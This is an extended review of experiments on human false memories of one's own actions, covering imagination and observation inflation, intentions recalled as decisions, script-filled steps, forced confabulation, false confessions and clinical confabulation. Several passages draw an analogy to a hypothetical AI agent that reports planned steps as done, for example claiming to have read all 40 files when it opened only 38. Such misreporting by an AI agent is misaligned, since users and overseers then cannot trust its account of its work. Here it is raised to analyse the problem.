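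The latest large test is a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect their data. In *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, Dudek and Polczyk (2025) had 279 people rate how confident they were that certain childhood events had happened to them. A week later, each person imagined three of six target events, chosen at random, and a week after that they rated the events again. Confidence rose by 0.74 points for imagined events and 0.18 for the others. The difference was clear, and regression to the mean can't explain it because the imagined events were chosen at random.

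Dudek and Polczyk mainly wanted to know whether people who distrust their memory are more susceptible, and they found no sign of it. They undermined some participants' trust in their memory, and gave some participants cues meant to help them separate imagined events from real ones. Among participants whose trust had not been undermined, confidence in imagined events rose by 1.15 points with no cues and 0.40 with two. Cues did not help the others. These comparisons are tentative because the overall test for such a pattern was not significant.

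Imagination inflation is therefore real, but it is small for childhood events. Brewin and Andrews found that in 13 of the 14 datasets with enough detail, imagining an event added no more than a point to people's confidence that it had happened and left the average in the lower half of the scale. Only a minority of participants changed their ratings, and imagining may have made them less sure that the event had not happened without convincing them that it had. Goff and Roediger's participants made a more serious error, because they falsely said they had performed particular acts in a particular session. The regression objection does not apply to their experiments because they did not select actions for low initial ratings.

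### Other people's acts remembered as one's own

People can also remember doing things they only watched. Lindner and colleagues (2010), in *Observation Inflation*, had participants perform some simple actions, such as shaking a bottle, and only read about other actions. Participants then watched another person perform some actions from each group. Two weeks later, they took a surprise test on what they had done themselves. Watching an action made them more likely to claim that they had performed it. The Association for Psychological Science's *False Memories of Self-Performance Result From Watching Others’ Actions* adds that this happened even when the researchers warned participants that it could happen to them.

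Lindner and colleagues doubted that source monitoring could explain observation inflation, because the effect persisted when they removed the sensory overlap between doing and watching, and when they told people to concentrate on signs of having acted. They proposed that watching an action activates the brain's programme for performing it, and that people later mistake this inner simulation for the act. Several findings are consistent with this proposal. *When Do We Confuse Self and Other in Action Memory?* reported a weaker effect when the actor belonged to an out-group. Kashihara, Kanayama and colleagues (2017), in *Attentive Observation Is Essential for the Misattribution of Agency to Self-Performance*, had 54 people attend either to the actor or to irrelevant objects in the background, and concluded that the effect depends on watching the action itself. The effect also shrinks when people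 make a conflicting movement while they watch.

Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024), in *Observation inflation as source confusion*, suspected that the usual test was partly responsible for the effect. The test covers only the first phase, when participants watched nothing, so people who remember watching an action cannot report it. Neszmélyi and Pfister designed an online task that included all the sources in one session. Participants dragged pictures of some objects into a box. For other objects, they commanded an artificial agent called SAM to drag the picture and watched it do so. For the rest, they only read the instruction.

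Participants were tested a day later. The 49 who could answer only "Yes, I performed it" or "No, I did not perform it" said they had performed 62% of the actions SAM had carried out and 47% of those they had only read about. A second group of 65, who could answer "performed", "commanded", "read" or "new", claimed only 26% and 21%. Having fewer answers to choose from apparently led unsure participants to claim actions, even though "No" would have been correct.

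The longer list also showed that people attributed 26% of their own actions to SAM, the same proportion as the SAM actions they claimed as their own. People therefore confuse two similar sources in both directions, without a specific bias towards the self, and earlier tests counted only one kind of error. Lange and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*, took the lack of a self-centred bias as evidence for source monitoring and against simulation. Neszmélyi and Pfister think the two accounts are compatible, because traces of simulated movement could be one of the features that make doing and watching hard to tell apart. That seems right, although it also shows how easily the source-monitoring framework can accommodate a finding that Lindner and colleagues had offered as evidence against it.

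Dragging pictures into a box is less distinctive than shaking a real bottle. Earlier studies found that people claimed to have performed 12% to 44% of the actions they had watched, but only 1% to 9% of the actions they had read about.

### Forgetting whether today's act is done

Someone who takes a pill every morning has many real memories of taking one. Sensory detail normally helps people recognize a memory of something they did, but it is little help in deciding whether they took today's pill, because the detail may come from yesterday. Unless they remember when they took it, a real memory of taking a pill can lead them to report falsely that they took today's.

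*Processes and Deficits in Output Monitoring* (Koriat and Ben-Zur, 1988) examines how people keep track of what they have already done. People who wrongly believe they have done something will leave it undone, and those who wrongly believe they haven't will do it again, as when someone tells the same joke twice. People who are unsure may check ("Have I told this story before?").

Koriat and Ben-Zur discuss the psychologist Kurt Lewin's older idea that an intention creates a tension which lasts until the task is complete. This would explain why people remember interrupted tasks better than finished ones. People might also be able to tell which tasks were unfinished, if they could feel the tension and recognise its cause.

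Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues (1998) studied the pill problem in the laboratory in *Habitual Prospective Memory and Aging*. Younger and older adults worked through 11 activities and had to make a particular response exactly once during each, after the first 30 seconds. After each activity, the experimenters asked whether they had remembered to make it. Older age and divided attention both led to more missed responses and more repeated ones. McDaniel, Bugg and colleagues (2009) later found that older adults repeated the action no more often than younger ones when it was more complex or when they allocated their attention better. A more complex action probably leaves a more distinctive memory.

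Repetition has causes other than poor memory in general. Koriat, Ben-Zur and Sheffer (1988), in *Telling the Same Story Twice*, asked people to recall words from a list. Older participants recalled fewer words than younger ones but repeated more of them. They were also worse at judging which words they had already said than at judging which words had been on the list. Their most common error was to think they had not yet said a word when they had.

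The older participants were denying acts they had performed, which is the opposite of an overclaim. In experiments where a cue for a key press appeared a second time, younger adults forgot fewer of the responses they had made, but they were much more likely than older adults to claim earlier responses they had failed to make. People with fairly good memory can therefore still err towards claiming acts they did not perform.

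### Intentions remembered as decisions

The closest human parallel to an agent that reports its plan as completed work is someone who decides to do something and later falsely remembers doing it. Albarracin, Sunderrajan and colleagues studied this error in five experiments about hiring (*Mistaking an Intention for a Behavior*, 2020). Sunderrajan's master's thesis, *Intention-Driven Illusory Behaviors* (2016), describes two experiments that used the same basic method.

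In the thesis, undergraduates played a manager who was choosing models for a clothing catalogue. They saw 15 application forms on a screen, each with a photograph. According to the instructions, an intern had attached the wrong photographs to some of them. Participants pressed Y or N for each form. On five forms, the photograph was correct, and the keypress officially hired or rejected the model. On another five, it was wrong, and the keypress recorded whether the participant intended to hire the model later, after someone had sorted the forms. Participants never got the chance to hire these models. On the last five, the control cases, nobody had yet checked the photograph, and the keypress recorded whether the gender on the form matched it.

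Enacting a decision and forming an intention took the same key press and much the same thinking, but the experiment otherwise distinguished them clearly. A screen before each form showed which kind was coming, and the text was green for official decisions, red for intentions and blue for control cases. Participants also took a short quiz on the rules beforehand and received feedback on their mistakes. They answered 87% of the questions correctly in the first experiment and 92% in the second.

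After a delay spent filling in personality questionnaires, participants saw the 15 photographs again, mixed with 15 new ones. For each photograph, they answered the question "Did you make an official final hire decision?" They could say that they had decided to hire, decided not to hire, or made no final decision. Sunderrajan counted either of the first two answers as a claim to have made a decision.

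The 128 participants in the first experiment said they had made a final decision on 73% of the models they had officially hired or rejected, 68% of those they had only formed an intention about, and 36% of the control cases. The difference between the first two figures was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, with 118 participants, the figures were 80%, 54% and 30%, and all three differed.

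Some of these claims must be guesses, since participants claimed a decision for 30% of the people whose gender they had only checked. A rough correction uses the threshold model. If participants guess "final decision" 30% of the time whenever they have no specific memory to go on, a rate of 54% means that they misremembered about a third of their intentions as decisions:

$$\frac{0.54 - 0.30}{1 - 0.30} \approx 0.34$$

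Both experiments also tested whether taking notes helps. In the first, one group wrote down only each intended model's code and their intention. Another added details, such as the model's features or a resemblance to someone they knew, and could invent a nickname or a story. A third took no notes. The third group claimed a final decision for 80% of their intentions, compared with 68% for those who wrote only codes and intentions and 57% for those who added details. Only the detailed notes reduced these claims by a statistically reliable amount.

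In the second experiment, one group took detailed notes on the models they intended to hire or reject, another took detailed notes on the models they officially hired or rejected, and a third took no notes. Discrimination ($d'$) and criterion ($c$) show how much each kind of note helped. Both are calculated from $H$, the rate at which participants claimed a final decision for enacted cases, and $F$, the same rate for intended cases. The group that noted enacted decisions had $H = 0.94$ and $F = 0.43$. Since $z(0.94) = 1.55$ and $z(0.43) = -0.18$, $d' = 1.55 + 0.18 = 1.73$ and $c = -(1.55 - 0.18)/2 \approx -0.69$.

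| Notes taken on | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.10 | −0.72 |
| Intentions | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.13 |
| Enacted decisions | 0.94 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.69 |

Participants without notes could hardly tell their decisions from their intentions, and they claimed to have made a final decision about three-quarters of the time for both. The two kinds of notes reduced false claims to similar rates, 45% and 43%. But participants who noted their intentions also stopped claiming some of the decisions they had really made, so much of their improvement came from a stricter criterion, like Ana's after her manager's warning in the earlier example. Participants who noted their enacted decisions made fewer false claims and more true ones. Their criterion was almost the same as that of participants without notes, so the gain came from better discrimination.

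The experimenters collected the notes before the test, so participants could not look anything up. The benefit must have come from how writing the notes affected people's memories as they encoded each case. Extra time spent on the noted models probably explains part of it, but it can't explain why noting enacted decisions also reduced false claims about models participants hadn't written about. Perhaps people reasoned, as in the "it had to be you" effect, that if they had made a final decision about someone, they would remember writing about it. Sunderrajan points out that the experiment could not separate better encoding from better use of memories at the test.

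These values of $d'$ are approximate. They come from group averages, which usually understate how well individuals discriminate when some are stricter than others. Each participant also saw only five models of each kind, and each group had only about 40 people. But the gap between 0.10 and 1.73 is much too large for these problems to explain.

A bigger worry is that participants in the thesis could not answer "I only intended to", just as Neszmélyi and Pfister's first group could not say that SAM had done the work. "I did not make an official final decision" was a correct answer for every intention, but people who were unsure may still have leaned towards claiming a decision. The 54% might be considerably lower with a fuller list of answers. However, Sunderrajan reports that in earlier unpublished experiments by Jones and Albarracín, people still made the error when they could say they were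 uncertain, when they had spoken their intentions aloud, and when the intentions were purely mental and the acts physical.

In the 2020 paper, Albarracin and colleagues tested the role of similarity more directly. As the source monitoring framework predicts, they found more confusion when the intention and the act required similar movements, and when people applied the same criterion to both. Keeping track of enacted decisions again reduced the error more than keeping track of intentions did. People who misremembered also went on to make errors in later tasks, even after the researchers controlled for guessing. So the false memory can affect what people do next, as when someone doesn't send an email because they believe they already have.

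Lewin's theory suggests that people should remember unfinished tasks especially well. Sunderrajan describes evidence that people retrieve words related to an unfulfilled intention faster than other words. For example, someone planning to visit a restaurant thinks of "waiter" more readily than "dog". But people can recall an intention easily without remembering that they haven't yet carried it out. In these experiments, they often seem to have mistaken a memory of the intention for a memory of the act.

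These percentages don't measure how often people misremember intentions as actions in daily life. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Paper* quotes Albarracin as saying that the team designed the method to produce a high level of errors. The method relies on many similar small decisions, and she expects the problem mainly with routine acts such as signing a form or taking a daily medicine. Sunderrajan doubts that people would make the same mistake about feeding their children.

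Some indirect evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In one set of interviews that Sunderrajan cites, children with asthma said they had trouble remembering whether they had taken their medicine. Sunderrajan also notes that people's intentions predict their behaviour better when researchers measure the behaviour by asking them about it. Some of those people may be reporting what they meant to do, although others may want to appear consistent.

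Phone apps can now record what a person has done, and Sunderrajan asks whether they make this kind of memory unnecessary. People forget to use them, or something interrupts them before they make an entry. An agent's harness logs each tool call automatically, so its record doesn't have those gaps.

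## Experiments on expected steps, leading questions and forced answers

People can remember steps that they never performed, planned or deliberately imagined, because those steps usually happen in that situation. Readers of a story set in a restaurant may assume that someone paid the bill even if the story doesn't mention it, and some later think they read about the payment. A question can also create a false memory if it assumes something that never happened.

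### Steps that a script supplies

Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed the idea of scripts in 1977. Bower, Black and Turner began *Scripts in Memory for Text* (1979) by checking that people's scripts agree. Thirty-three students listed what people do at a restaurant, and only four of the 730 actions they wrote down appeared on just one student's list.

In a recall experiment, 18 students read 18 stories of about eight lines each, describing everyday routines. Some routines appeared in only one story. Others appeared in two or three versions, such as visits to a doctor, a dentist and a chiropractor. Each story left out more than half of the roughly 20 usual steps in its routine. Twenty minutes later, the students wrote down what they remembered. Usual steps that were not in the story made up 19% of the actions they wrote down for routines with one version, and about 30% for routines with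 two or three.

Some of these additions may not have been memory errors. The instructions asked for the exact words but accepted the gist, so a student could have added "he sat down" as a fair paraphrase without believing that the story contained it. The next experiment asked about belief more directly. Half an hour after reading the stories, 45 students rated statements from 1 ("very sure I did not read this sentence") to 7 (very sure they did). Their average ratings were:

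| Versions of the routine read | Stated steps | Unstated script steps | Other false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| Two | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| Three | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

After one version, students' average rating for the unstated steps was 3.91, close to the scale's midpoint of 4. This means they were undecided on average, though the same figure could come from a mixture of confident yeses and confident noes. After two or three versions, they leaned towards thinking they had read those steps.

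Bower and colleagues proposed that reading a story leaves a record of it and temporarily raises the activation of the general script. Every story about the same routine adds to that activation, which would explain why a second version matters. In their model, someone who sees a test sentence first looks for it in the record of the story and confidently accepts it if it is there. If it isn't there and fits no script, they confidently reject it. If it isn't there but does fit a script, they judge by how active that step is, and they can't tell whether the activation came from this story, another story or the script itself. Bower and colleagues described this source monitoring failure two years before Johnson and Raye published their account of reality monitoring.

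Under the same model, people can confuse steps that share little except their place in the routine. A hygienist X-raying Bill's teeth and a nurse checking John's blood pressure both come before the patient sees the dentist or doctor. For unstated steps of this kind, the average rating rose from 2.73 to 4.73 when students had read other versions of the routine, but the experimenters had not balanced their materials for this comparison.

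*Memory for scripts in young and older adults* also describes an alternative from Schank and Abelson, who suggested that people store a pointer to the script and separately record at least the steps that deviate from it. If people record nothing else, an ordinary step leaves no trace of its own, whether or not it happened.

In their last experiment, Bower and colleagues found that students remembered events that interfered with a character's goal better than they remembered routine steps. So people may remember a step that goes wrong, but a skipped step may leave nothing to remember because it isn't an event.

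### When imagining helps

General knowledge can also change the memory of a single sentence, as when people remembered a sentence about a dropped pitcher as saying that the pitcher broke. Imagining performing an action makes people more likely to falsely remember having performed it. Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2021), in *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*, tested whether imagining also makes errors like the pitcher one more common.

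In their first experiment, 120 people read 60 Portuguese sentences such as "The karate champion hit the cinder block". Later they saw each sentence with its key word missing and filled the gap. Answering "broke" instead of "hit", for example, counted as an inference error. People who had imagined each sentence made this error for 36% of the sentences, compared with 49% for people who had tried to memorise them and 46% for people who had only paid attention. But the imagining group had spent five seconds looking at a blank screen after each sentence, while the other groups did arithmetic.

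The second experiment, with 113 people, separated the two factors. People who imagined still made fewer inference errors than people who memorised (41% against 47%), but a Bayesian analysis was inconclusive. The evidence for a difference in correct answers was stronger when a blank screen followed each sentence, with 46% correct for people who imagined and 32% for people who memorised. When arithmetic followed each sentence, the difference was too small to be sure of.

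These results limit what one can conclude from imagination inflation. Maraver and colleagues suggest that imagining something strengthens the memory of it, whether it is true or false. Their participants imagined what the sentence described, whereas participants in the inflation experiments imagined actions they had not performed. This explanation is sensible, but nobody checked what the participants pictured, and someone who pictures a karate champion's blow could easily picture the block breaking too. Participants in the second experiment also left fewer than one gap in ten blank, so some of their errors were probably guesses they would not have defended as memories.

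### Crucial and minor steps

Readers expect to fill gaps in a story, but a film of a simple task seems to show everything. In 2006 Gerrie, Belcher and Garry showed people a film of a woman making a sandwich, with either the most crucial or the least crucial steps cut out. Viewers later claimed to have seen missing steps of both kinds, but more often the least crucial ones (Gerrie, 2007, *Person and Event Characteristics Affect False Recognitions*).

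A likely reason is that viewers notice when a crucial step is missing and remember noticing. Gerrie's later experiments support this. When people watched an event out of order, they spotted fewer of the missing crucial steps and were more likely to claim later that they had seen those steps. The order did not affect how many missing minor steps they spotted. People with higher working memory capacity were less likely to claim they had seen missing crucial steps, but no less likely to claim they had seen missing minor ones.

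Gerrie also found that a warning before the film reduced false claims more than one given afterwards, including for minor steps. Perhaps people warned in advance can watch for gaps, while a later warning can only make them more cautious about what they claim.

All these participants watched someone else. The woman who made the sandwich would also have remembered her own movements, so the experiments don't show that people add missing steps as readily to accounts of their own work. They also don't show whether viewers who claim to have seen a clip remember it or inferred that it must have been there.

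### The arithmetic of reporting from expectation

Someone who reports what usually happens will usually be right. Suppose the agent in the 40-file example ignores its execution record and turns each line of its plan into a claim that it read the file. It opened 38 of the files, so the proportion of true claims is

$$\frac{38}{40} = 0.95$$

The two false claims are about the two unopened files, which are the only ones the reader needs to act on. A reader who has already seen the plan learns nothing from this report.

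In signal detection terms, the agent's hit rate is $H = 1$ because it claims all 38 opened files, and its false alarm rate is $F = 1$ because it also claims both unopened ones. Its report therefore does not discriminate between opened and unopened files. The usual correction for rates of 1 adds half a response to each count and one to each total, which gives $H = 38.5/39 \approx 0.987$, $F = 2.5/3 \approx 0.833$ and a $d'$ of about 1.3. That value would suggest moderate discrimination, but it comes entirely from the unequal sizes of the two groups.

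Suppose a second agent checks its record carelessly. It correctly lists the two unopened files as unread, but it also lists two files that it did open. Its reader opens all four, two of them unnecessarily, and misses nothing. Both agents' reports are right about 38 of the 40 files, so item-by-item accuracy is 95% for both and can't show which report is useful.

A single sentence about the whole job is much less likely to be true than its parts. If an agent opens each planned file with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that it opens all 40 is

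$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

An agent that always wrote "I reviewed all 40 files" would then be wrong in about seven jobs out of eight, even though it does 95% of the work.

### Questions about things that never happened

Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza (1998) studied what happens when an interviewer insists on an answer. Children and college students watched nine minutes of a film and then answered questions about it, some about things that were clearly not in it. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other answered only when certain. Everyone later took a test on whether they had seen each detail in the film or talked about it in the interview. People who had been made to invent answers tended to remember some of their inventions as part of the film.

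Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) extended this to whole events. Their film showed a camp counsellor losing her balance and falling. The interviewer told participants that a prank had caused the fall and made them say what the prank was, who played it and how. Participants showed little sign of remembering the prank as real after one week, but after eight weeks they remembered the entire invented event as real. Chrobak and Zaragoza later proposed that people are more likely to remember an invention as real if it explains something they really saw, such as the fall.

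The delay is some evidence that people come to believe what they invented. If they were only humouring the interviewer or trying to be consistent, they should repeat the invention most often soon after the interview. One would also expect the delay if people forget how they came to make up the story sooner than they forget the story itself.

*Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) combined 25 results from 12 studies with 1,387 participants. The effect was measured as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. The overall effect was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.00, but the studies varied so much that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.84 and 2.05.

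The overall figure is hard to interpret because it mixes two comparisons. Forced answers produced clearly more false memories than control items did ($g = 0.87$), but fewer than answers that people had volunteered ($g = -0.36$). The volunteered answers came from studies by Kathy Pezdek and colleagues, in which some participants could say "I don't know" when asked, for example, what logo was on a suspect's plain shirt. Those who answered anyway were more likely to give the same answer later than those who had been forced to answer. Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that volunteered answers contained more of the sensory detail that real memories have. People may also have volunteered answers they already half believed.

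Riesthuis and colleagues urge caution because the effect was not significant in experiments that compared separate groups of people ($g = 0.32$). But half of those 18 comparisons were between forced and volunteered answers, and these lower the average effect, so the use of separate groups may not explain the result.

Their other warning is that a question about an event that never happened is itself false information. Someone who later remembers a prank may have got the idea from the interviewer's claim that there was one, and making up the details may have added little. The experiments therefore show that the whole procedure creates false memories, but not how much of the effect comes from being forced to answer. A user asks an agent the same kind of question by saying "What did the tests show?" when no tests have run.

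In experiments by Zaragoza and colleagues, an interviewer responded to some of participants' invented answers with "That's right" and to others with a neutral "O.K." A week later, participants had more false memories of the confirmed answers and were more confident in them.

### Confessing to a key press

People can also accept someone else's false account of their own actions. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996), Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel gave students a reaction-time task on a computer and told them not to press the ALT key because it would crash the machine. The computer then crashed by itself, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. None of the students had pressed it, and all denied it at first. Some had worked at a fast pace and others at a slow one. An accomplice posing as another participant said in some sessions that she had seen the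 student press the key, and in others that she had not seen it.

The experimenters recorded separately whether students signed a confession, whether they came to believe they were guilty, and whether they invented details to match. To test for belief, they had another accomplice question the student about what had happened, out of the experimenter's presence. Overall, 69% signed, 28% spoke as though they had pressed the key, and 9% invented details about how they had done it. All three were more common among students who had worked fast and faced a witness than among those who had worked slowly with no witness.

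Most of those who signed therefore showed no sign of believing the accusation. In a separate demonstration of the task, seven of the eight students confessed. One of them explained that when two people tell you that you did something, you more or less have to agree with them.

Even a student who believed they had pressed the key may not have had a false memory. Someone typing quickly could well hit a key without noticing, so it is reasonable to trust a witness who says it happened. Such a student drew a false conclusion from false evidence, but did not necessarily remember pressing the key. The invented details are better evidence of a memory error, but they were rare.

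Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent but Proven Guilty*, accused people of an act they had not committed, then either showed them a doctored video of it or only told them that a video existed. Everyone signed a confession, so the experimenters could not tell from signing who believed they were guilty. People who saw the video were more likely to believe they were, and according to *Can false denials turn fact into fiction?*, 63% of them fully accepted their guilt.

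Newring and O'Donohue used a computer crash to study the effect of one interrogation tactic in *False Confessions and Influenced Witnesses* (2008). PBS's *Study Offers Disturbing False Confession Insights* (2011) describes a version by Jennifer Perillo and Kassin based on the Reid technique, a common method of police interrogation. Woody, Stewart and Pulos combined experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis, *The prevalence of false confessions in experimental laboratory simulations* (2018).

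Students in such experiments usually have little to lose, although Kassin has said that several still confessed when told they would have to pay hundreds of dollars for the computer. Laboratory rates can't show how often innocent people confess to the police, but databases of wrongful convictions show that some do. Kassin et al. (2025) review these databases together with the experimental evidence.

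### Falsely admitting and denying one's own acts

*Can false denials turn fact into fiction?* tested whether people's own false statements can mislead them, whereas in the confession experiments the accusation came from someone else. Thirty students heard and saw an experimenter perform 24 simple actions, such as crossing the arms. They performed eight of the actions themselves, imagined eight and did nothing with the other eight. They then sorted cards naming the actions into piles for "performed", "imagined" and "nothing".

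Next, the students told the experimenter ten times about each action they had performed or imagined, saying "I did" or "I did not" as convincingly as they could. Nearly all these statements were true, but each student falsely denied one action they had performed and falsely admitted to one they had only imagined. Then they sorted the cards again.

Sixteen of the 30 students (53%) came to say they had performed the action they had only imagined. False denials had almost no effect. No student changed their answer about the denied action from "performed" to "imagined", and one changed it to "nothing".

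The students were probably not just sorting less carefully the second time, because their errors on the falsely admitted action account for the whole fall in accuracy. Accuracy for imagined actions fell from 75% to 67%, or about 0.64 of an action per student. Sixteen students moved the falsely admitted action to "performed" and another four moved it to "nothing", which makes $20/30 \approx 0.67$ of an action per student. On balance, students did no worse on the seven imagined actions they had told the truth about.

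The researchers think the asymmetry arises because performing an action leaves a memory of movement, which is hard to lose. Someone who denies the action may also have to recall it with each denial, which would strengthen the memory. Someone who falsely admits to an action may picture doing it, and so give the imagined act some of the detail of a real one.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of falsely admitting to an action from the effect of imagining it, because the students had already imagined every action they falsely admitted to. They had also watched the experimenter perform every action, and watching alone can lead people to claim actions as their own. Students who had just insisted ten times that they had done something may also have sorted the card to match, whatever they believed. Belief seems the likelier explanation, because the students sorted the cards without the experimenter's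 involvement and were asked about what they had done in the first task, but the experiment did not test belief separately.

Only 30 students took part and each denied one action, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. The session also lasted only about half an hour. Chrobak and Zaragoza's participants took more than a week to start remembering an invented prank as real, so a test on the same day may be too early to show how denial affects memory.

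## Clinical cases and experiments on confabulated explanations

Some people with brain damage clearly believe their false memories, because they act on them. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist hospitalized after a brain aneurysm burst. She was sure she worked at the clinic and kept walking out of therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with inflammation of the brain searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Healthy people are seldom this wrong about what they are doing, but they can be badly wrong about why they did something.

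### Confabulation after brain damage

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described such patients in the late 19th century. Many were malnourished alcoholics who could no longer form new memories, which doctors now call Korsakoff's syndrome. Today the problem most often follows a burst aneurysm, a head injury or encephalitis. According to Schnider, every reported patient with a well-defined injury had damage to the back of the inner orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes, or to areas directly connected with it. Yet only a minority of people with typical damage there remain confused about reality for long, so the location of the injury doesn't fully explain the problem.

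Schnider distinguishes four kinds of confabulation: wrong items given in memory tests, false statements in conversation, fantastic stories that are completely implausible, and false ideas that patients act on. Most theories of confabulation ignore these differences, which is one reason the theories disagree.

The oldest theory is that patients invent things to cover gaps in their memory. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces it to Karl Bonhoeffer, who described confabulation from embarrassment in 1901. If this were the only cause, patients would confabulate whenever they couldn't remember, but *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites several studies in which they did not. Asked "What did you do on March 13, 1985?", they tended to say that they didn't know, as anyone would. A related theory is that patients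 remember what they wish were true, but some confabulations are unpleasant. Schnider accepts that gap-filling explains some false statements in conversation, but not the ideas that patients act on.

A second group of theories attributes confabulation to poor checking at retrieval. Asaf Gilboa, Morris Moscovitch and others propose that people normally check the content of a memory before they accept it, and that confabulating patients let wrong memories through. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye also propose a failed check, but of the memory's source. A third group of theories, including those of George Talland and Gianfranco Dalla Barba, attributes confabulation to confusion about time. This fits the many confabulations that place real events at the wrong time, as with the psychiatrist, who had seen patients every day years earlier.

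Schnider's theory is that these patients fail to suppress memories that are irrelevant to the present. He tests it by showing people a long series of pictures and asking them to say when one repeats. In the first run they can rely on familiarity, because only repeated pictures look familiar. They then see the same pictures again and must report only repeats within the second run. Every picture now looks familiar, so they have to sense whether it has already appeared in this run. Someone who takes a pill every morning has much the same problem deciding whether they have taken today's.

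Healthy people can easily tell whether a picture has already appeared in the current run. Amnesic patients who didn't confabulate did about as well in later runs as in the first. Patients who confabulated increasingly claimed to have already seen pictures that were appearing for the first time in that run. The more of these errors they made, the more confused they were about the date, the place and their situation. When they stopped making the errors, they also stopped confabulating.

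In healthy people, brain activity distinguishes pictures that are new to the second run within 200 to 300 milliseconds. The activity that marks recognition comes later, at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain filters out irrelevant memories before a person can consciously check them. He links this filter to extinction, the ability to stop expecting a reward that no longer comes. The psychiatrist kept going to see her patients even though she never found them waiting. In one experiment, patients like her did as well as other amnesic patients at learning which of two faces would have a target on its nose, but they found it harder to switch when the target moved to the other face.

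If the filter fails, patients may also store their own thoughts as if they were real events. Schnider reports that some later remember experiencing things they had only talked about. Someone who remembers doing something they had only planned makes the same mistake, but in these patients it is part of a much wider disorder.

The evidence for Schnider's theory is good but comes largely from his own research group, and the task has weaknesses. It predicts confabulation less well when researchers choose patients by the cause of their brain damage instead of matching them on the severity of their amnesia. Answers also depend on how readily the person calls a picture a repeat. One patient was so wary of the second run that he said no picture was a repeat, and made no false claims. After the researchers told him that correct recognitions counted too, he showed the usual errors. The theories may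 also be compatible. Gilboa and colleagues found confabulating patients who failed both Schnider's task and a task that required telling pictures from close lookalikes. Schnider's group found that healthy brains respond differently to the two tasks, so these patients may have had two separate problems.

### Reporting movements of a paralysed arm

Some people paralysed on one side after a stroke do not know they are paralysed, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a description of one such patient, CR, who always claimed that her left arm worked. When asked to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds "she appeared to be satisfied with her performance".

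A widely used model of movement could explain how this happens. When the brain sends a command to move, it also uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel like, then compares the prediction with signals from the body. People's awareness of moving comes mainly from the prediction, and they notice that something went wrong when the mismatch is large. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes healthy people who drew lines with a hidden hand while a computer shifted the dot that showed their movement. Their hands veered by up to ten degrees to compensate, yet most reported drawing straight lines.

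Jenkinson and Fotopoulou explain in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* that researchers disagree about where the process fails in anosognosia. Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients never form an intention to move, so they have no prediction that the arm's stillness could contradict. This explains why patients don't discover their paralysis, but not why some feel that they have moved. Chris Frith and colleagues proposed that patients do form the intention and the prediction, but don't register the mismatch because too little information comes back from the limb. Anna Berti and colleagues proposed that the damage is in the system that compares the prediction with what the limb does.

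In *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008) tested how intention affects awareness of movement in eight patients with a paralysed left hand, four with anosognosia and four without. The patients saw a realistic rubber hand, which they took for their own left hand. In some trials, the researchers told patients to move the hand. In others, they led patients to expect that an experimenter would move it, or gave them no reason to expect movement. In the critical trials, the rubber hand stayed still. Afterwards, the researchers asked, "Did your left hand move?"

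Patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that their still hand had moved when they had intended to move it themselves. When they had expected the experimenter to move it, they could correctly say that it had stayed still. Patients without anosognosia did not claim that the hand had moved, whatever they had intended. An inability to see or attend to the left side does not easily explain this result, because the patients with anosognosia noticed that the hand was still when they hadn't tried to move it. The result also counts against Heilman's view that these patients never form an intention to move, since their intentions affected their answers.

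Eight patients is very few. The test statistic in the paper, $U = 16$, is the highest that two groups of four can produce, and it means that every patient with anosognosia showed the effect more strongly than every patient without it. But eight people can be split into two groups of four in

$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

ways, so chance alone would produce a separation this complete, in the predicted direction, about once in 70 tries. The reported probability of less than 0.001 therefore looks too small if the test compared eight people. Other evidence does support intact intentions. When asked to reach with the paralysed arm, one patient with anosognosia tensed the neck muscle that people normally use for that movement. In another study, eight such patients were as good as other paralysed patients at judging how they would grasp a handle.

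These patients had the evidence in front of them and still reported what they had intended. They resemble an agent that ignores an execution record in its context window more than one that has lost the record. But seeing a record later can help. One patient recovered her awareness suddenly and permanently after watching a video of herself failing to use her left arm. The video let her see the failure from outside and when she wasn't trying to move. She later said she had kept hoping she could move, so wishing may also have contributed to her unawareness.

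Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues (2009), in *Reality monitoring in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tested whether patients with this condition also have trouble with reality monitoring in general. In their first experiment, people read words such as "pen" and then either saw a drawing of the object or imagined one inside an empty circle. Later they had to say which drawings they had seen and which they had imagined. Ten patients with anosognosia did significantly worse than seven paralysed patients without it, who did about as well as healthy people.

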